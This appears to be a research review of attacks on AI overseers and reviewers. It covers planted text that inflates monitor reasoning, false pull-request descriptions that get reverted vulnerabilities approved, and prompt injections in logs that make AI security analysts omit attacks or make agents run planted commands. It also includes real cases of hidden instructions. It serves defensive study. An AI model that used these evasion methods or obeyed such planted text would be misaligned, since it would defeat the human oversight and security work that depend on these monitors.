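Planted text that resembled the overseer's own safety analysis was much more effective. It multiplied reasoning tokens by 13 to 63 across eight models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In working agent systems, the peak increase in waiting time ranged from 18-fold for a desktop agent to 148-fold for a group of agents sharing an overseer. One poisoned document could delay agents that never read it, because their actions waited in the same queue.

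An obvious remedy is to cap the overseer's reasoning, but the operator then has to decide what happens when the overseer reaches the cap without a verdict. If the system lets the action through, an attacker can get a harmful action approved by making the overseer run out of tokens, and if it blocks the action, an attacker can stop legitimate work the same way. Zhou and colleagues also report that more capable models could reason for even longer, because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

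Text that resembles an overseer's own reasoning can change the verdict too. In *Reasoning Hijacking* (2026), attackers plant false criteria in material that a model is classifying, such as possible spam or toxic comments. The model still performs its operator's task but applies the false criteria. The paper found that defences that protect only the operator's instruction were insufficient. A check for whether an overseer has gone off-task would probably miss this attack as well.

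### Harmful content in long inputs

An overseer can miss harmful content simply because the input is long. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three models numbered lists of sentences from social media and Wikipedia discussions and asked for the numbers of the hateful, offensive or toxic ones. This task is content moderation, so the results apply directly to overseers that moderate content.

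The researchers kept the number of harmful sentences in each list fixed and added harmless ones. As the lists grew, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a larger share of the sentences they flagged were harmless. The models found explicit abuse more easily than implied abuse. Llama 3 found harmful sentences most easily near the beginning of a list and least easily near the end.

The models often estimated the total amount of harmful content quite well but picked out the wrong sentences. A moderator that reported only a count could therefore look accurate and still fail to identify the post that needed to be removed.

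The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the main tests used inputs of 600 to 6,000 tokens. The lists were random collections of sentences, without the structure of a real discussion or an agent's record. Models from 2026 that monitor agents also miss more harmful actions in very long transcripts than in short ones.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) provides some evidence that length itself is responsible. The report tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as finding a fact in a long document, and varied the length while keeping the difficulty the same. Performance became less reliable as the input grew. Adding one sentence that resembled the right answer lowered performance, adding four lowered it further, and the effect was larger in longer inputs. Chroma sells a database for finding relevant passages, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it has published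 its code.

An attacker who can add text can therefore make a harmful item harder to find by adding a lot of text or by adding text that looks like the item. Padded phishing emails use the first method. An operator can respond by checking the material in small pieces, but this can produce many false alarms. When Llama 3 checked one sentence at a time, it caught 89% of the hateful sentences, but more than half of its alarms were false.

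## Do descriptions and false assurances turn a code reviewer away from a fault?

A false description can turn an AI code reviewer away from a fault, but how easily depends on the model, the kind of fault and the attacker's effort. Stock claims that the code is safe mostly fail against current review tools. Descriptions that an attacker has rewritten to answer the tool's objections have succeeded almost every time.

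### Why code review is a clean test

On most software projects, a contributor proposes a change through a pull request, which contains the altered code, a title, a description and a commit message (a short note stored with the change). The contributor writes all of these, along with any comments in the code. An experimenter can rewrite the title, description, commit message and comments without changing what the program does.

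Code review also has something close to an answer key. When an open-source project repairs a security fault, the repair is usually public, and the fault often has an entry in CVE, a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Researchers can show a reviewer the file from just before the repair and from just after it, and check whether the reviewer flags the first and clears the second. They need both versions because a reviewer that flags everything would catch every fault without being able to tell faulty code from repaired code.

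### Telling a model that the code is safe

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 247 vulnerable files and 250 repaired ones. Each model received every file under five framings: a neutral request, a weak or strong suggestion that the file contained a vulnerability, and a weak or strong suggestion that it didn't. The strong suggestions named the type of vulnerability. The study made 14,910 queries in total.

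The table compares the neutral request with the strong claim of safety.

| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "safe" | Repaired files flagged, neutral | Repaired files flagged, "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
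| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

Under the neutral request, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97.2% of the faulty files but also 96.8% of the repaired ones, so it was barely telling the two apart. With the claim of safety, it flagged only 3.6% of the faulty files. This fall reflects a drop in how often the model flagged any file more than a lost ability to find faults.

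The researchers checked 240 of the flags on repaired files by hand and found that about a quarter pointed to a real bug other than the repaired one. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. The true false-alarm rates are therefore lower than those in the table, though still high for most of the models.

The researchers also read the reasons that the models gave for flagging vulnerable files. Opus 4.5 named the real fault in 54.0% of its flags under the neutral request and 61.5% under the strong claim of safety. Multiplied by the detection rates, these figures mean that it correctly identified the fault in about 52% of the vulnerable files under the neutral request and 55% under the claim. For Sonnet 4.5 the figures are 41% and 44%. By this measure, the claim of safety did not make the two newest models less likely to find the real fault, because the flags they lost were mostly for the wrong reason.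 Under the same claim, GPT-4o-mini named the real fault in only 8 of 247 files.

A flag with a bad reason can still be useful if it makes a person look at the file, so the lost flags matter. But "detection fell by 22 points" is a misleading summary of Sonnet 4.5's results.

The strength of the claim mattered a lot. The weak suggestion that the code was secure lowered the detection rate by less than two points in four of the six models, although Haiku's detection rate fell by 54 points.

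Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, found a similar pattern in eight models. They varied who had supposedly written the code, how the prompt described the task, and what an earlier scan had supposedly found. Changes in context that led a model to flag more of the vulnerable code also led it to flag more of the harmless code, by almost exactly the same amount. They compare context to a volume knob because it changes how readily a model flags code without making the model any better at finding faults.

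Describing the author as an expert sometimes made the reviewer more suspicious instead of less. When told that a senior security engineer had written the code, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable samples that it had passed both under a neutral prompt and when told the author was a junior developer. It found the actual fault in only two of the nine.

These experiments put the framing in the reviewer's instructions, which an outsider normally can't change. They show that models are susceptible to framing, but an attacker needs a way to get the framing to the reviewer to exploit this.

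### Putting old faults back

The pull request is such a channel. Alexopoulos and colleagues took 33 vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had repaired, and prepared pull requests that undid the repairs. They ran these through isolated copies of the projects, using each project's chosen review tool. This was Anthropic's Claude Code for 17 of the vulnerabilities and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, for the other 16. The setting should favour the reviewer, because the project's history contains the original repair.

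When the description only listed the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. CodeRabbit's three acceptances came from a bug, which the researchers reported to the company. An attacker would rarely have succeeded by resubmitting a rejected change. When the researchers resubmitted each one ten times, Claude Code accepted 4% of the resubmissions and CodeRabbit accepted 8%.

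They then tried fixed templates containing claims of authority, assurances that the code was correct or false descriptions of the change, alone and in combination. The tool accepted only one change in 264 tests, and rejected it in all five reruns.

Some templates backfired. Claude Code accepted one change with the bare description, but rejected it when the description claimed that the change added a protection it removed. In another review, it wrote that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments".

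Tailored descriptions did far better. A language model wrote an argument for each change, specific to its code, and 15 of the 33 changes passed at the first attempt. After up to ten revisions against the reviewer's feedback, 32 passed. Four of these had also passed with the bare description, so the tailored text changed the outcome for 28 of the 29 changes the tools had originally rejected. Each revision cost less than $2.

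One successful description contained a formal-looking proof that users could never reach data beyond their permissions. The proof relied on the check that the change removed, yet the reviewer gave the change 10 out of 10 for security. In another case, CodeRabbit ran a text search to look for a safeguard, and a planted comment matched the search, so it appeared to find the safeguard.

The only failure involved a function that runs any text it receives as code. Such functions are a well-known danger sign, and CodeRabbit flagged this one in every round.

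An attacker who stops at the first acceptance may have been lucky, so the researchers had each accepted change reviewed five more times. Claude Code accepted 76% of these reruns and CodeRabbit 66%. The researchers also took the 17 cases that had needed revision and generated ten new descriptions for each without any feedback. In seven cases, at least one of the ten was accepted, but no accepted description passed all five reruns. The revisions therefore succeeded mostly because of the feedback rather than the extra attempts.

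To carry out this attack, the attacker needs a copy of the reviewer to practise on. For open-source projects this is usually easy to get, because they often publish their review settings and anyone can open an account with a commercial service. In the Claude Code tests, the attacker used the same model as the reviewer, which may have made the task easier. The researchers didn't test human reviewers, but they expect people would find the descriptions suspicious. A project that merges changes on the AI's approval alone is much more exposed than one where a person also reads the code.

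### What removing the words restored

If the text caused the wrong verdicts, removing it should correct them. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this by deleting different parts of the text before the review.

| Text removed | Claude Code: changes not rejected | CodeRabbit: changes not rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 of 17 | 15 of 16 |
| Description | 5 of 17 | 11 of 16 |
| Description and commit message | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
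| Description and code comments | 1 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| All three | 1 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

With all three removed, the reviewer passed only changes that it had also passed with the bare description. This is good evidence of attention steering as defined earlier, because the program's behaviour was the same in every row.

Most of the effect on Claude Code came from the description. CodeRabbit could be misled by the commit message or the comments alone, so an operator who hides only the description would leave most of the problem in place. The study did not measure how removing this text affects reviews of honest changes, where a description can explain something the code doesn't show.

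### Assurances and alarms

Code reviewers often read reports from other software as well as from people. A static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, might report that a necessary check is missing (an alarm) or present (an assurance). In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) examined what happens when such reports are false.

The researchers wrote their own analyser so that they would know which of its notes were true. They gave the notes to models that were auditing C and C++ functions, which are self-contained pieces of a program. The study used 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions and eleven model configurations, for a total of 16,572 audits.

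The model reviewed code under six conditions: no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about operations the repair affected, only true notes about other operations, a false assurance, and a false alarm. A false assurance stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it lacked, and cited a line number. A false alarm stated that a repaired function lacked the check the repair had added. The model could disprove either claim by reading the function.

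Simple accuracy is a poor measure here. A model that already flags nearly every function can't be pushed much further by a false alarm, and it may also keep flagging whatever an assurance claims. Liu and Gao instead measured how far each false note moved the verdict towards its own claim, compared with true notes about the same operations:

assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions

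alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for repaired functions

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

An asymmetry of zero means the models followed both kinds of false note equally, and a positive value means they followed assurances more. Liu and Gao devised the measure after seeing results from four configurations, so they wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. The mean asymmetry was +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and it was positive for six of the seven.

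False assurances moved the new models' verdicts towards "safe" by 11 percentage points on average. False alarms backfired, moving verdicts away from "vulnerable" by 6 points, which accounts for about a third of the asymmetry between the two effects.

The results for one model, deepseek-chat, suggest why. A false assurance cut its detection of vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, while a false alarm raised the share of repaired functions it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%. The model disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. It typically went to the relevant line and found the check when told that one was missing, but when told that one was present, it more often repeated the claim and moved on to something else.

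The model could usually have caught the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it, in a separate call, to check each claim against the code, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Most of the difference in how the two affect its reviews seems to come from whether the model checks the code, so a false assurance steers its attention in a fairly literal sense. But the model also rejected 45% of the *true* alarms in this test, so some of its resistance to false alarms may be a general tendency to dismiss alarms.

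By contrast, another model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. False assurances did not mislead it on the first set of functions, but they lowered its detection by 11 points on a later set.

These notes also had more authority than a stranger's claim, because the prompt presented them to the model as the output of a static analyser whose analysis was exact for the function's code. A contributor who makes the same claim in a pull request has no such endorsement, which may partly explain why the fixed templates failed. The result applies most directly to an attacker who can corrupt the tool or convincingly imitate its output.

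### An instruction that failed and a check that helped

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models check assurances. The most promising was to reword each assurance as a claim that still needed verifying. On the first set of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82%, a highly statistically significant increase.

The effect then failed to replicate on 192 new pairs. Detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily have been chance. The researchers had picked the best of four strategies on the same functions they used to measure its success, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Anyone who tries a few warnings in a prompt and keeps the best one is likely to make the same mistake.

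Moving the check into a separate step worked better. One call to the model compares every claim with the code, and the auditing call then receives the remaining notes and a list of the claims the code contradicts. Liu and Gao settled on this method before testing it on 300 new pairs. Deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's rose from 78% to 84%, which was not a statistically significant increase.

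The 12-point gain is about twice what deepseek-chat had lost to the false assurances on those functions, probably because a refuted assurance is a strong clue that shows exactly which check is missing. An earlier comparison supports this explanation, since silently deleting the refuted claims raised detection by 6 points, while showing them as refuted raised it by 13.

An attacker who makes a specific false claim could therefore end up pointing the reviewer to the fault. But this only happens if the reviewer can tell from the visible code whether the claim is true. If the claim is that some other system filters the input first, the checking step can only mark it as unconfirmed.

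### Why one study found almost no effect

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) is more reassuring. Thornton wrote 100 short programs with one vulnerability each and showed them to eight models, once without comments and once with comments that falsely claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code. The comments changed detection rates by at most five percentage points in either direction, and no change was statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 95% to 94% and GPT-5.2 from 93% to 92%. More elaborate comments, which named fictional reviewers or cited real security standards, were no more effective at misleading the models on a subset of 30 programs.

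This conflicts with the other studies less than it appears to. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that their fixed templates failed, and the 7-point fall they measured for Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant either. A test with 100 programs can also miss a small effect. By Thornton's calculation, even losing five detections and gaining none would have fallen just short of significance.

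Thornton's task was also easier than the one in the controlled study by Alexopoulos and colleagues. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional analysers could find every fault in them. The files in the controlled study had a median length of 707 lines. Shahriar and colleagues found that claims about the author had about twice as much effect on faults that require reasoning about the program's state as on faults with a recognisable pattern. CodeRabbit did not overlook the function that runs text as code, which fits this finding.

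Two of the studies tested Llama 3.3, which allows a closer comparison. Thornton's comments lowered its detection rate from 72% to 71%. Shahriar and colleagues forged the details of a pull request, with a respected author, a list of passed checks and a reminder that false alarms cause delays. The model then failed to flag 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously flagged.

Part of the gap arises because the two studies counted differently. Thornton's figure is a net change, in which Llama lost 12 detections and gained 11. Shahriar and colleagues counted only losses, which would make Llama's figure 12 out of 72, or 17%. The code in their study was also so difficult that about half of the models' flags were false alarms regardless of context, which means many of the "suppressed" detections may have been little better than guesses. The forged details had less effect on commercial models, suppressing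 16% of detections for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 33% for GPT-5.2 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Thornton did not measure false alarms, because every program in the study was vulnerable. Without safe programs, anything that makes a reviewer more willing to raise an alarm will look like an improvement. That includes the study's recommended defence of giving the reviewer a static analyser's findings, which produced the highest detection rate, 96.9%. Liu and Gao, by contrast, found that true notes improved accuracy by only two points.

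The amount of planted text also matters. *Adversarial deception* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, tested seven models on 100 malicious scripts with false safety notices added. As few as 20 notices cut one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while most of the flagship models resisted. When the notices made up more than a quarter of a file, detection across the models rose to 99% because the repetition looked suspicious.

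The biggest difference is probably the attacker's effort. Thornton wrote the comments once and excluded attackers who revise them against a particular model. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker on the same 33 vulnerabilities. Templates produced one success, which could not be repeated, while revised descriptions produced 28. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) reports success rates above 90% for comments adapted to the detector's feedback, far higher than for a simple fixed comment. Thornton's result is reassuring about attackers who are careless or can't practise on the reviewer, but it gives little reassurance about those who can.

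## What happens when an attacker writes the evidence under review?

An attacker who writes part of the evidence can get an AI security analyst to leave the attack out of its report, even when the analyst never labels the attack harmless. Forged authority, forged formatting and plausible cover stories often work, while blunt commands mostly fail. Most measurements come from small or older models. In the most detailed test on a late-2026 model, planted text had much less effect, although the model also left out some attacks when no text was planted.

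### How an outsider gets text into a log

Attackers can write parts of a log, the running record that a program keeps of its own activity. When someone requests a web page, the server records the time and the network address behind the request. It also copies in the name of the page and the User-Agent, a line in which the visitor's browser describes itself. Both of these come from the visitor's software, and an attacker can make it send almost anything. Attackers also choose the name in a DNS query, which asks for the network address of a website. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a framework for investigating intrusions, separates the fields that attackers control from the others before a model reads them.

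An attacker can plant text in a log with a request that gets blocked. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how researchers at the security company Tenet did this using a request that Cloudflare's firewall blocked. The firewall logged the request, including its User-Agent.

The attacker also has plenty of room for the text. The documented limit for a Windows user name is 20 characters, but in tests for LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, the record of a failed login kept 120 characters in the user name and another 120 in the domain name.

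Companies usually send their logs to a central system that parses the entries and raises an alert when they match a rule. If a model triages the alerts, the planted text reaches it inside one of them. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis et al., 2026) considers the step from the alert system to the model the most critical trust boundary.

LevelBlue planted text in web, remote-login and Windows logs, and in each case a model's summary gave a false source address. The Windows summary also named a payroll computer instead of the real one, so an analyst who relied on it would have investigated the wrong machine. These were single demonstrations on unnamed models, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

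### Why the analyst has to read hostile text

Claude Code's overseer avoids much planted content because it receives no tool outputs. A log analyst can't avoid it this way, because the hostile text is often the evidence. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker's database command may be in the requested web address, and an analyst that never sees the address may not recognise the attack. The attacker can also include a message to the reviewer in the same request.

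This problem is even harder in criminal and corporate investigations. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence comes from the party under investigation and that the examiner must read it closely. The paper distinguishes text that commands the model from text that falsifies the content of the evidence, as the false assurances in code review did.

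### Four kinds of planted text

The most useful measurements come from Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*. They generated 200 synthetic log entries for each task, of which 120 recorded attacks such as SQL injection or automated password guessing. They then added text to one outsider-controlled field in each malicious entry. The text was of four kinds:

- a blunt command to disregard earlier instructions and call the entry harmless
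- forged authority, such as a note in the name of security staff who have supposedly cleared the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log or the format of a finished verdict
- a command disguised as encoded data

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Pandey and Bhujang tested every combination of text and task without defences and under three defences, a total of 48 conditions.

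Without defences, a blunt command never got the model to label an attack harmless. Forged authority succeeded for 82 of 120 attacks (68%), and forged structure for 17%. The disguised commands failed in every condition.

The study reports no run without planted text, and a strict test of attention steering needs one for comparison. The results for disguised commands are a rough substitute. The model reported every attack that came with such a command, so its ordinary error rate on these logs was probably close to zero, and forged authority probably caused nearly all of the 68%.

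Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that blunt commands would suppress 92% of the attacks, but the real figure was zero. A company that tests its analyst only with well-known commands could therefore trust it far too much.

### Summaries that leave the attack out

Forged structure had a modest effect on labels but a very large one on summaries. Without defences, 96% of the summaries omitted the attack, softened it or concluded that no action was needed. None of the summaries contained an explicit "harmless" label, so a program that checked only for such labels would have missed all of the roughly 115 successful attacks.

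Omission is harder to catch than suppression. A person can find suppressed attacks by checking a sample of the entries marked harmless. To find an omission, they have to work out from the log what the summary should have mentioned, then check whether it did. A vague warning shouldn't count as a mention. When Breitinger and colleagues score a model's conclusions, they count an error as a successful attack unless the model's warning is specific enough to lead the examiner to the error.

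Pandey and Bhujang suggest that summaries are more vulnerable because the model has more to decide, including which evidence matters, what to leave out and how to express uncertainty. This is plausible, though they did not test it directly.

The contrast between 0% and 96% may be less clear-cut than it looks. The 96% combines omission, softening and false reassurance, without separate figures. The one summary quoted in the paper also includes the statement that the entry "has been classified as benign", which most readers would call a label. The 0% may therefore depend on the format the scoring program checked for. A real monitoring program could easily have the same weakness.

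### What the defences did

All three defences put tags around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. One did only this, another also removed suspicious phrases, and the third also restricted the answer to a few labels or prewritten sentences. The table shows how often forged authority and forged structure succeeded. For summaries, success includes omission and softening. For advice, it means recommending no action or discouraging escalation.

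| Defence | Authority: labels | Authority: summaries | Authority: advice | Structure: labels | Structure: summaries | Structure: advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 49% | 34% | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and warning | 15% | 44% | 11% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags, warning and phrase removal | 22% | 35% | 21% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Tags, warning and restricted answers | 33% | 24% | 20% | 16% | 38% | 10% |

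Restricting the answers raised the success rate of forged authority against labels from 15% to 33%. The margin of error is 7 to 9 percentage points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang argue that the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim, and that having fewer possible answers lets the claim tip more decisions towards "harmless". They did not test phrase removal and restricted answers together.

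Across all the tasks and kinds of text, the attacker's average success rate fell from 26.6% without defences to 17.3% with tags, 13.2% with phrase removal and 11.8% with restricted answers. This average understates how often the stronger attacks worked, because half its weight comes from blunt and disguised commands, which rarely worked even without defences. For forged authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. An attacker who knew which text worked best on each task would succeed even more often.

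A fixed output format helped much more in tests reported in *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026), presented at the security conference Black Hat Asia. Four models investigated a compromised Windows computer on which an attacker had planted an instruction to report no threat. The attack succeeded in an average of 62.5% of trials under three loosely worded requests, but in 3% when the request set out the steps and demanded a strict format.

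That format required the model to list its reasons and any suspicious files, whereas Pandey and Bhujang restricted only the final answer. The planted text also included an instruction to write a stock sentence that did not fit the format, so an attacker who knew the format might have had more success.

Pandey and Bhujang's results have other important limits. They tested one small model on synthetic logs, and their attacker never revised the text after seeing a result. The model also read one entry at a time, while real analysts often read many together.

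The number of log entries a model reads at once can greatly affect whether planted text works. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* (2026) describes 2,250 runs in which five small open models summarised logs containing text that was meant to get an attacker's email address listed as the incident contact. The attack succeeded in 60.4% of runs with ten entries, one of them poisoned. With fifty entries it never succeeded, although the poisoned entry reached the model every time. Repeating the poisoned entry in a batch of ten cut the success rate to 13.6%. Large batches are not a reliable defence, because an analyst who searches for one type of suspicious event will often get only a few entries.

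### Agents that can act on a log

If the model reading a log can also run commands, planted text can change what it does as well as what it reports. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tests this on agents that debug cloud systems. The benchmark has 42 log samples, 32 with an attack and 10 harmless for comparison. Many of the attacks imitate ordinary repair advice. Shah ran eight models five times on each sample, under three sets of instructions, and intercepted every command before it could run.

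The table gives the results when the agent had permission to fix problems. The first two columns and the last column cover the samples with attacks.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued any dangerous command, harmless samples | Noticed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% |
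| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

When the instructions told the agents to report their findings and run nothing, Llama still issued the planted command in 30% of trials. The other models did so in less than 2%.

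Noticing an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. Sonnet 4.6 noticed most of the attacks and never issued a planted command. But it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of trials, compared with none on the harmless samples, so the planted text had apparently influenced its repairs. Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 15.6% of trials, but this is weak evidence of any influence because it did so about as often on harmless samples. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a command as suspicious, removed the attacker's web address and issued the rest of the command.

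The "noticed" column probably understates some models' ability to spot attacks, because Shah's software stopped each trial at the first dangerous command, which gave a model that acted immediately less chance to comment. LogJack gives good evidence of hijacking and some evidence about whether models notice attacks, but almost none about whether the agents' reports leave out the real fault, which Shah did not measure.

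Commercial filters missed nearly all of the 32 attacks in the same samples. Microsoft's Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool outputs. An open-source classifier caught one attack and raised one false alarm. The filters detected the same planted text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Shah thinks timestamps, service names and error messages make the text look like normal operations.

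Sonnet's result of zero may not carry over to other settings. SC Media reports that Tenet's attack worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running the same model. Tenet disguised its text as a security scanner's finding. In another Tenet demonstration, an AI agent that analyses errors repeated the attacker's "fix" as its own conclusion, and a coding agent trusted it. An overseer that reads only another model's summary may therefore still be reading planted text, with no sign of where it came from.

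### Results on newer models

*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher success rates than Pandey and Bhujang did. Its benchmark has 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Splitting the planted text across several entries, to get past filters that check one entry at a time, still worked 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, stronger prompts and output checks cut the success rate to 8.4%. The 83.4% average covers hiding an attack, raising false alarms, stealing data and taking over the output, so it does not measure omission alone.

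Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, had Gemini 4, one of the strongest models available, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite triage alerts from a simulated company. Fixed strings phrased as commands made Flash-Lite close one case but didn't make Gemini 4 close any.

Canale then had another model write cover stories, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance, and revise them after seeing only the verdict. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 22% of the cases after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 wrongly closed 17% after one attempt, and up to three more attempts did not raise that figure. These percentages exclude cases that the models had already closed without planted text. Gemini 4 had already closed four of 28, so the attacker roughly doubled the number of cases the model wrongly closed, though the numbers are very small.

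Ordinary mistakes were a bigger problem. In a separate run with no adaptive attacker, Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms, but it also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that earlier software had detected from the analysts' queue. Canale reduced such losses with a fixed rule that sends the riskiest alerts to people without passing them through the model first. In a complete system with this rule, the adaptive attacker hid none of the seven attacks it targeted. That is encouraging, but seven attacks are far too few to be conclusive.

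Canale measured whether alerts reached the analysts, not whether a written report left out important facts, so the 96% result for summaries has not been closely replicated on a current model. There is some evidence that fairly recent models soften their findings. *ALIBI: Adversarial Legitimacy Injection in Binary Input* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to the code-comment attack of the same name) tested malicious files containing a false cover story. It found that GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 reported lower severity and confidence even when they kept the correct label. Security teams often deal with the most severe alerts first, so a correctly labeled file could still wait longer for human review.

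## Has this been seen in real use?

Attackers have been planting text for AI overseers since at least June 2025, but there is very little evidence that it has worked outside tests. The known cases involve malware scanners, email filters, peer reviewers and an ad checker. None involves an overseer that monitors an agent.

| First reported | Who planted the text, and where | Intended reader | Effect shown |
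|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | An unknown malware author, in a program | AI malware analysts | None; two models ignored it |
| July 2025 | Researchers, in their own papers | AI peer reviewers | None in a later test |
| August 2025 | Phishers, in a fake password warning | AI email analysts | None |
| December 2025 | A malware author, in a fake coding tool | AI scanners of software packages | Unknown |
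| December 2025 | Scammers, on a sales page | AI advertisement reviewers | None known |
| May 2026 | Phishers, in emails padded with harmless text | AI email filters | None; the filter caught both published examples |
| June 2026 | The makers of a software worm, in a package | AI scanners of software packages | Some AI products refused to analyse the file in tests |
| June 2026 | A group aligned with North Korea, in Mac malware | AI malware analysts | None |
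| June 2026 | Phishers, in an email with fake browser data | AI email filters | None; the filter caught it |
| October 2026 | Phishers, in an email with hidden instructions | AI inbox assistants | None |

### How text can reach a model without a person seeing it

Web pages and most emails are written in code that describes how the text should look. A person sees the result after a browser or mail program applies that code, but a model often receives the code itself, or all the text extracted from it. If the code makes a passage tiny, transparent or the same colour as the background, the person sees a blank space but the model still receives every word. White text in a PDF works the same way, because software that extracts the text usually ignores its colour.

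Other text never appears on screen. Web pages contain comments and descriptive labels that browsers don't display, and many emails include a plain-text copy that most mail programs don't show. In malware, an attacker can put a message in a comment or unused data, where it doesn't affect how the program runs.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found that about 70% of the planted instructions in their web survey were in parts of a page that browsers don't display. But Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that 37.8% of the planted text was in plain view, including some in page footers, which few people read.

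### The first cases, in 2025

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a malware sample to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files. The program contained a command for any AI model analysing it to drop its task and report finding no malware. In Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), analysts gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the command. The program looked half-finished, and the analysts could only guess why its author had included the command.

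Academics have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 such papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists such instructions by type. Ten papers simply demanded a positive review, three urged acceptance, and the most elaborate instructions specified which strengths to praise.

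Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, tested five of these real prompts by inserting them into two other papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected and asking GPT-4o for reviews. The prompts had no measurable effect on the scores (p = 0.83). A much longer prompt from an earlier study raised the scores, and the prompts that Collu and colleagues wrote themselves raised them further.

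GPT-4o's scores had little room to rise. In a preliminary test, it gave the two rejected papers averages of 8.3 and 8 out of 10 with nothing planted in them. Stronger prompts still raised the scores, so the real prompts were probably weak. But there is too little evidence to support Collu and colleagues' conclusion that the real prompts did not meaningfully affect peer review. They tested one model on two papers, and nobody knows which of the original papers an AI model reviewed, or which model was used.

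Some authors may now be using subtler methods. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a controlled study in which rewriting papers, without changing their science, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. Such rewriting steers the reviewer's attention without hiding anything that an audit could find. It is also hard to distinguish from ordinary good writing, so counting real cases may be impossible.

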